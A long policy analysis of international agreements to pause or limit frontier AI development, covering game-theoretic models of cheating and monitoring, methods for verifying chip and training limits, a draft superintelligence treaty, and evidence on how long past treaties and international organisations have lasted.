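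The model has a leader and a follower. Capability ranges from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the leader covers this range in 18 months at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

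Diffusion closes a share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The multiplier is 2 when *u* is about 3.9.

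The leading country can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Both countries can pause together for longer and use the time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race and 27% after a 12-month joint pause. Those figures assume that the first country to reach the highest capability level also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is 99% in a race and still 79% after a 24-month joint pause.

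During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years, a change inspectors would miss if they tracked only the capability gap.

#### The condition on monitoring cost

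Gan combines this shrinking window with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country values its own survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They split control equally unless one breaks the pause and the other fails to respond in time. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. In the notation used above, mutual restraint is therefore worth *R* = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same arithmetic gives *T* = 3.2, *P* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6.

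Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings per month. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheating country that is caught in time ends up in a race and receives *P*, while one that is not receives *T*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the chance of timely discovery is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). This is the same fraction as in the repeated game, and here it is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The monitoring rate *m* must therefore be at least ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*)]/*w*, which rises as the response window shortens.

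Monitoring also costs money. Each country pays *η* for every unit of *m*, and it will not pay more than it gains from cooperation, which is *R* − *P*. Both countries can accept the agreement and keep to it only if

ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*)]/*w* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/*η*.

Gan sets *η* at 27. The left side is then 0.383/*w* and the right side is 1.5/27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the countries would refuse to pay for the inspections. At month 24, cooperation would be worth 0.70 to each country after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 from racing.

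An agreement can last longer if it requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify this. In the simulation, matched research reduces the risk during a 36-month joint pause by 32%. Gan applies the same reduction to the game, which raises *R* to about 2.6 and keeps cooperation possible through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without matched research, extends this to month 31.8. The model no longer applies at that point, because the pause would end and the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up, so month 31.8 is not a predicted breakdown.

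| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (end of the model's range) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and uses only its own research | Never possible |
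| Leader could also win by cheating for a period that shrinks from 12 months as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| Development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

#### What drives the dates

All these dates come from a model with speculative inputs, not from observations of how governments behave. Gan takes the 18-month development period, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan chose the monitoring cost for illustration, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and reports checking all of its output.

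Gan makes an especially important assumption, that a secret advance counts as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. But if the follower in the simulation cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the highest capability level first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile in this model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

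The standard for deterrence is also modest. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, and it would bring no gain only on average. A government that feared permanent domination would probably want better odds. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome throughout, so the model shows when cooperation is possible but not whether governments would choose it.

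The risks in the game are milder than those in the simulation, where racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. When Gan puts the simulation's risks into the game, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after it catches the follower cheating, because racing would be too dangerous. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive and the threat to restart more believable, but cooperation is still possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

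The dates therefore deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that the ability to cheat can grow unnoticed while the capability gap stays stable. This holds under a wide range of Gan's inputs, as long as computing power keeps growing during the pause. If an agreement also capped the number of chips, this reason for the window to shrink would largely disappear.

### Domestic politics, more players and different beliefs

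These models treat each country as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. Fearon lists elections and unstable governments among the reasons leaders discount the future. A leader who cared only about results while in office, and had a 15% chance of losing office in each period, would give the future the same weight, 0.81, as a party that feared the end of the race. That leader might break an agreement that would serve the country well for decades.

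Officials within a government can also disagree. President Eisenhower and Dulles saw the nuclear arms race as costly, while the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Fearon cites, argues that the heads of the American armed forces did not. Domestic opposition can also protect an agreement, as when Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Retaliation is harder to use when an agreement has more parties. If ten countries agree to pause and one cheats, any of the others can punish it by resuming development, but this also ends the benefits for the eight other countries that complied. Each may prefer to leave the response to someone else. A country that refuses to join could also keep advancing while the leading countries pause, which would shorten how long they could safely wait. However, more parties may make the initial agreement easier to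 reach because, as Fearon notes, a state that holds out for better terms in a large negotiation risks being left out of the deal.

Governments may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose one of Gan's two governments believes each catastrophe risk in the game is a fifth as large, so it puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 8% instead of 40%. Its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.78, and cheating becomes more tempting. By Gan's formulas, it would accept enough monitoring to deter its own cheating only if the other country had at least 33 months to respond. The longest response window in the main example is 12 months, so the agreement could not hold even at the start, however worried the other government was.

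## Detecting and penalising defection

Gan's model uses one number to represent everything inspectors do to discover a secret advance. Real verification, meaning checks by someone other than the party that made the promise, would combine several activities. An agreement to limit advanced AI could require checks on stocks of AI chips, large training runs, the deployment of finished models, and research.

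### What inspectors would need to see

Large collections of chips are the easiest to check. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centres with 100,000 such chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

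Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could have slow cables fitted between groups of chips, so that the chips could run finished models but not train large ones efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this option as especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

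Deployment is harder to check, because the danger depends on what a model is used for, and a dangerous use may not need many chips. Scher and colleagues worry most about models that do AI research themselves. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved considerably since then.

Research that needs little computing power is the hardest to check. A few people might be able to develop a new approach to AI on ordinary computers. Better algorithms also weaken the other checks, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, since those chips would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for their proposed ban. If algorithms kept improving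 at the historical rate, a run of 10²² operations would produce an equally capable model after about 4.2 years, and the same 16 chips could finish it in a week. Gan's response window shrinks because computing power grows, but better algorithms could shorten it even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### How the checks would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared activities are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade, so strict checks at declared sites achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

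Each state first declares its data centres and chips and reports what it uses them for. Inspectors then compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records and track new chips from the factory. New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so sales records alone would leave large gaps.

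At a declared site, inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They can check how the chips are used through compute accounting, in which the operator logs the work each chip does and inspectors rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. The site passes if the confirmed work leaves too few spare chip-hours for a prohibited training run.

Special hardware could do some of this with less access for foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe three versions:

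- Security features inside a chip could record its activity.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data they exchange with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing a site has done.

Ideally, inspectors could analyse these records without seeing the models or data.

The other three of their six "layers" of verification depend mainly on people. Whistleblowers can report secret projects, inspectors can interview staff, and national intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the suspected state's permission. Other governments may find the agencies' evidence hard to check for themselves.

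The papers broadly agree about which methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately, while the vast majority of approaches they reviewed need years of research. One exception, a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be. They expect that states could circumvent the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip controls will take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site or have the chips switched off.

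Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But access is what governments, including China's, are least willing to give, and the methods that would best protect their secrets are not ready. The six layers are also not fully independent, since a secret project with a small, loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

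### Checking compliance without enforcing it

Some of the proposed hardware could also block prohibited work. In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that an agreement enforced automatically by chips may be less durable than one that relies on governments to respond. Their proposed device is a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip and provides trustworthy information about its activity. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only provide evidence, and a state that discovers a breach responds by dropping its own restraint. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices enforce common rules, which change only when all or most of the parties approve an update.

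Suppose one state finds a flaw that frees all its chips from the common rules at once. Its rival's chips are still bound, and the rival may need months to find a way to release them. If the devices only provided evidence, the rival could resume development as soon as it discovered the breach, so the first state would have less time to build a lead and less reason to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie support this with a model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth *V*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *k*. If it does not, the state that defected first wins with probability *q*. Losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable when

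*V*(1 − *k*)*q* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *k* = 10%, neither state gains by defecting as long as *q* is below 0.74. If the other side discovers a breach quickly and responds at once, *q* should be close to 0.5. A flaw in rule-enforcing chips could push *q* much higher.

The result is sensitive to how much a state values winning. If *V* is 2, the limit on *q* falls to 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start. A high enough risk of catastrophe can make the agreement stable whatever *q* is. The paper puts that threshold at 1/*V*, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*. When *V* is 4, the threshold is therefore 75% rather than 25%.

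As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, assuming that losing is as bad as catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

The two powers may also start from unequal positions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join an agreement, but with their example values, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state, slightly more than cooperation. It would prefer the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more, or if its rival offered concessions.

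Verification is not enough if a breach can give a state a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. If breaches were detected almost immediately, a state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in April 2025. The threat of a response must also be credible, and in the riskier version of Gan's model it is not credible at first.

Whether verification alone works better than enforced rules depends on how enforcement would fail. If a state had to tamper physically with one chip at a time, it would gain little before its rival noticed, and chips that enforced the rules would also prevent a sudden exit. Verification alone has the greatest advantage when a single software flaw could unlock many chips at once. However, it leaves both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips. Even if this made the agreement less likely to collapse, a collapse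 could do more harm because the race that followed could be extremely fast.

### Who could punish a leading power

In this model, the United States and China could each punish the other's defection by defecting too, without anyone's help. This penalty is poorly suited to small violations, since few governments would abandon a whole agreement over one refused inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. That would require both sides to want the agreement to continue.

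Other penalties would need more help from third countries.

| Penalty | Who could impose it on the United States or China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Any government or whistleblower with evidence | The accused state can deny it, and intelligence agencies may not want to reveal their sources |
| Loss of market access | A large market such as the EU | Its own companies would lose access to leading models |
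| Export controls | Countries that make advanced chips or the equipment for them | Existing chips keep working |
| Sanctions | A coalition of trading partners | Both countries can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council |
| Matching defection | The other leading power | It ends the benefits of restraint for everyone |

Exposure is the easiest of these, and the others depend on it, because few countries will act without evidence. Exposure alone may also correct a breach if the accused state wants to preserve the agreement. The Soviet Union, for example, eventually agreed to remove its illegal radar.

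Export controls could in principle hurt either the United States or China. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. But to punish the United States, the Netherlands or Taiwan would have to act against a country whose military support they rely on. China already faces American controls, so the threat of more is weaker. Relaxing those controls as a reward for compliance might work better. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might be able to replace some blanket bans if it could verify how foreign buyers used its chips.

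Sanctions have a mixed record even against much weaker states. Most UN sanctions on Iran ended after it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A coalition sanctioning a leading AI power would also face the evasion and backsliding that Drezner found in joint sanctions, and many of its members would depend on that power for chips or models.

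### A draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that combines most of these methods. It would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The institute thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current techniques.

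The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, with themselves as its only initial members. The main obligations are as follows:

- States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
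- Owners of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities.
- States would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.
- Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and asylum.

The draft's fifth article requires states to find and consolidate every covered group of chips within 120 days, but the implementation plan in an appendix allows two years for the smallest groups. A state acting in good faith could therefore be in breach after four months, and other parties might struggle to distinguish its delay from deliberate concealment.

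A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

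These procedures would work much better against a small country than against the two leaders, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory and, it appears, a finding against itself. To respond to a violation by the other, each would have to rely on its own intelligence and on its right to withhold approval for the other's monitored training runs.

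Any party could also take protective action without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Unlike Iran and Iraq, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be far more dangerous to carry out and probably less believable.

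A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. But a government leaving in order to race has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, and mention stronger options they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently shut off the other's chips. These switches would make a sudden exit harder, but they would also create the risk that concerns Aarne and Petrie, in which one side escapes its restrictions while the other is still bound.

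#### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They outline a path to it, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information each year and notify each other of large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would follow, along with tests of the verification methods, before the full agreement took effect. The last two stages cover safety research and, eventually, the safe development of superintelligence.

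This would let both countries test inspections before their security depended on them. But the early steps are shallow, so compliance with them would be weak evidence that either country would comply with a halt in training. Chips would also spread and models would improve during the delay, and Scher and colleagues warn that verification could become much harder or even impossible.

#### How it could fail

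Scher and colleagues concede that even a fully implemented agreement could fail. A country outside it might build superintelligence, or a member might run a secret project. Researchers might develop a form of AI that needs far fewer chips. A sudden advance could also overtake the limits. The transformer, the design behind current language models, produced roughly two years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress at once.

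The draft keeps existing chips in use, which adds another risk because a defector could start with the chips it already has. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

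They also recognise that leaders who fear a secret project might abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first. A mistaken suspicion could have the same effect, so inspectors would need to clear compliant states quickly as well as catch violators.

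## How long older treaties and multi-stakeholder bodies have lasted

No agreement like the draft treaty on superintelligence has taken effect, so researchers have to judge its prospects from older agreements of other kinds. Governments have founded several hundred international organisations since 1815, and political scientists have recorded what became of them.

### How often international organisations die

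Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count by the political scientist Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations, or 39%, no longer exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them ended within ten years. Almost half, though, merged with another organisation or were replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the UN.

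*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) uses a narrower definition of death, which excludes organisations that have a successor. By that definition, 136 of 532 organisations died between 1909 and 2014, and the average risk was about 0.7% a year. At a constant 0.7%, an organisation would have a 93% chance of surviving ten years. The record of AI arrangements is still too short to rule out an annual failure rate of 19%.

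The lower figure is a poor guide for AI because the risk is higher for young organisations and during major wars. The data also include only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular full meetings. Summit declarations and company pledges have none of these, so the statistics don't directly measure the durability of most of the arrangements that governments and developers have made since 2023.

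Counting only the organisations that have died also treats idle ones as successes. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year in which a standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. For active organisations, Gray compared trade among members with the amount predicted from their economies, distance and shared languages. Organisations whose members traded at least that much counted as alive, and the rest as "zombies". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

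A zombie organization is roughly what the second section called a dormant body. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, stopped holding full meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and did not hold another until 2012. A dataset that records only foundings and dissolutions would count it as active throughout.

The 38% is a rough figure, because trade depends on much that a secretariat cannot control. An organisation can also fail at its first task and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States did little to free trade but built what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray deals with this by distinguishing stagnation from change and comparing each organisation's meetings and activities with its earlier ones. Researchers could do the same for the network of AI testing institutes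 by counting its joint tests each year.

### Which features predict survival

Debre and Dijkstra examined a random sample of 150 organisations, stratified by type, over two centuries. Organisations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive, and secretariat size was the only significant predictor. Flexibility made no measurable difference, although Debre and Dijkstra had expected it to help, since negotiators put escape clauses and amendment procedures into treaties to cope with shocks. Wars between members, economic crises and changes in domestic politics also did not explain which organisations survived.

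*What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, reaches a different conclusion, finding that external shocks are a leading factor. Both findings could be correct if a shock endangers many organisations at once and a large staff helps some of them survive. Governments may also give large staffs to the organisations they value most, in which case hiring more people would not save an organisation that its members no longer wanted. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and do not claim to settle it. Size does not guarantee survival either. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, though major organisations die much less often than minor ones.

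Gray's results also suggest that staffing matters. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials could act independently of member governments, or if they were based in cities where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees there, relative to other headquarters in the region. A one-point rise on this scale was associated with about five times the odds of being a zombie rather than alive. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM scores about one, and consultants found that its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, struggled to fill senior posts. However, hardship pay is an indirect measure of staff quality, and it also reflects crime and political instability, which could harm cooperation in other ways.

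Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated how several features affect the risk that an organisation dies in a given year. The figures below are their coefficients converted into multiples of that risk.

| Feature | Risk of death | Compared with | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose mandate | 0.17 times | Economic organisations | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Technical or scientific mandate | 0.47 times | Economic organisations | 0.25 to 0.90 |
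| Security mandate | 1.8 times | Economic organisations | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Any member announced its exit in the previous year | 1.6 times | No such announcement | 0.4 to 6.3 |
| A founding member announced its exit in the previous year | 5.3 times | No such announcement | 1.4 to 20 |

Technical bodies have about half the risk of economic ones, probably because governments gain from shared standards and have little reason to fight over them. That is mildly encouraging for an organisation that develops common methods for testing AI. An agreement to limit the AI systems that leading powers may train would be more like a security organisation, a type whose estimated risk is higher but also less certain.

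### Threatening to leave, and leaving

The table shows no clear link between an ordinary member's exit and an organisation's death, but the interval is wide enough to include a sixfold increase in risk. Only about 7% of the organisations that died had previously lost a member through withdrawal, so most died for other reasons. A founder's exit is more dangerous, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest this is because it deprives the organisation of leadership and legitimacy.

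They also report that organisations are more likely to survive after an economically powerful member leaves, perhaps because the remaining members unite or agree on reforms. This result needs caution because the coefficient is about −37, which would reduce the risk of death practically to zero. Such estimates usually arise when an event never occurs in the data, so probably no organisation died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit.

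An AI organisation might survive such an exit and still be of little use. The United States has most of the world's known AI computing power, so if it left, the organisation could keep its secretariat, budget and nearly all its members but have no influence over most of the leading developers.

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members or their power is declining. Populist and nationalist governments are not consistently more likely to leave, though some have done so.

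States often threaten to leave international organisations to get better terms, but they carry out only about 10% of these threats. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. He cancelled the withdrawal after obtaining lower costs for the United States. A count of exits would not include this case, even though the threat changed what the organisation required of its members. A leading AI power could weaken an agreement in the same way without leaving it.

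About half of the states that leave later return, according to the 2026 brief, though the same researchers' 2024 article gives 40%. The United States left the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, in the 1980s and returned roughly twenty years later, in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026. UNESCO could withstand absences that long, but an agreement on frontier AI probably could not, because the decisive advances in Gan's model take far less than five years.

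#### The American withdrawals of January 2026

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all intergovernmental organisations (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). On 7 January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list alarming and unprecedented, but they think it is less drastic than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. Some other bodies on the list, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States could not have left them. It kept its seats in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it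 has the largest share of votes. Most bodies have waiting periods before a withdrawal takes effect, so this or a later administration could still reverse some withdrawals.

This is less reassuring for AI governance, because most of the non-UN bodies on the list are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes, and many AI arrangements have the same light structure. The American government kept the memberships that give it formal power and dropped many that only let it take part in discussions. If it applied the same test to AI, the UN Global Dialogue would be an obvious candidate for withdrawal, while Pax Silica, which the United States leads, would be fairly safe.

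One powerful state's departure can also encourage others to leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that such sequences are unusual, and the countries may have had the same complaints from the start.

#### The mine-ban treaty

The parties to the 1997 Ottawa Convention promised never to use, produce or stockpile anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, and for over 25 years none of them left. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, each had concluded that it might need mines to defend its border. Russia, the United States and China had never joined the treaty.

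The five governments followed the treaty's rules for withdrawal, announcing their reasons, obtaining approval at home and giving the required six months' notice. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way, because the treaty does not allow a state to complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict. It instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

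The mine ban treaty still holds for most parties, but many of them face no threat that would make mines useful. The five that left are a better test of its durability. They had complied for years, but that record did not predict their withdrawal once a neighbour outside the treaty became more dangerous. Smaller states that renounced military uses of AI could also reverse course if a hostile neighbour adopted them. Notice periods would help less with AI, because mines take time to make and lay, whereas a government could copy an existing model onto its own computers within hours.

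### Bodies that include companies

The statistics above cover organisations of states. Private companies hold most AI technology, so schemes in which companies make the promises are a closer comparison.

Responsible Care is one of the best-studied examples. The main trade association of the American chemical industry adopted the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental practices. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties, and the association relied on peer pressure among members.

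*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the government to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical firms. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms, so comparing emission levels alone would have been unfair to the programme. The paper also compared how quickly each group improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

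The selection effect here was the reverse of the usual one. Companies with poor records may have gained most from being seen to belong, and without inspections or expulsions they could keep that benefit while doing little. The programme survived and later required outside certification. King and Lenox studied the period before that change, so their results are evidence against promises without checks rather than against self-regulation in general. American law also required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined, which gave King and Lenox an advantage that researchers studying AI lack.

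MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent about a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, reviewed 40 international ones in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). These initiatives set voluntary standards for companies in industries such as timber, palm oil and clothing. The review concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from harm by companies or helping those harmed obtain a remedy. It found that companies kept too much influence over the rules, while workers and local communities rarely had real power. MSI Integrity did see value in the initiatives as places for learning and building trust.

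Many of these bodies had still lasted for years. The review provides weaker evidence of causation than King and Lenox's study because it has no comparison group of similar companies outside the schemes. Some initiatives may have achieved a little where governments would have done nothing. The review's findings probably apply to AI governance where outsiders can speak but cannot inspect a developer's models or delay a release.

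### The Montreal Protocol

The following four cases show in more detail what happened under pressure. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to reduce, and later to end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They had to impose costs on their own manufacturers, and any country that stayed out could hope to attract the business.

The Montreal Protocol required parties to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them, so countries that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member has since ratified the treaty.

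One test came in the mid-1990s, when Russia reported that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending production. The other parties pressed it to restrict its exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000. The parties treated the breach largely as a lack of capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but trade limits gave Russia a reason to accept the help.

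In 2018, atmospheric scientists exposed a secret breach of the treaty when they reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. A second group traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. The culprits were probably private manufacturers breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty.

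The Montreal Protocol has held, although researchers disagree about why. Its trade measures made it costly for countries to stay out, and its fund helped them afford to join. But DuPont, the American company that was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and manufacturers found substitutes for most uses at modest cost. This supports Downs and colleagues' view that the early cuts were shallow. The effects of the substitutes, the money and the trade rules cannot be separated in this case because all three arrived within a few years of each other.

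The trade measures have a possible counterpart in AI. Because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, a group of states could allow chip sales only to countries that accept the same rules. Substitutes would be harder to find. A chemical company could stop making one refrigerant and sell another, but a developer that agrees not to train a more capable model has no equally profitable product to sell instead.

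The CFC-11 episode is also less reassuring for AI governance than for ozone protection. Scientists could detect the breach from air samples without anyone's permission, yet they discovered it about six years after it began. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but the response windows in Gan's main example are far shorter.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for one year from the start of the talks on 31 October. The British did the same, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. Each power only made public statements about its own conduct, without signing a treaty or accepting inspections.

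These commitments were conditional from the beginning and became weaker. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, a Western ally that had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960.

Relations between the superpowers worsened in 1960 and 1961, especially over Berlin, and military advisers on both sides wanted to test new warheads. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Its first test, on 1 September, ended a moratorium that had lasted almost three years. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. Over the next few months the Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever produced.

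The Soviet Union concealed its preparations for testing. A long series of tests takes months to organise, so the Soviet government could gain a head start while it was still complying with the moratorium. President Kennedy blamed the lack of inspections, and said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without them. But inspections were not needed to discover the return to testing, because the Soviet Union announced its decision and other countries could easily detect large explosions in the atmosphere.

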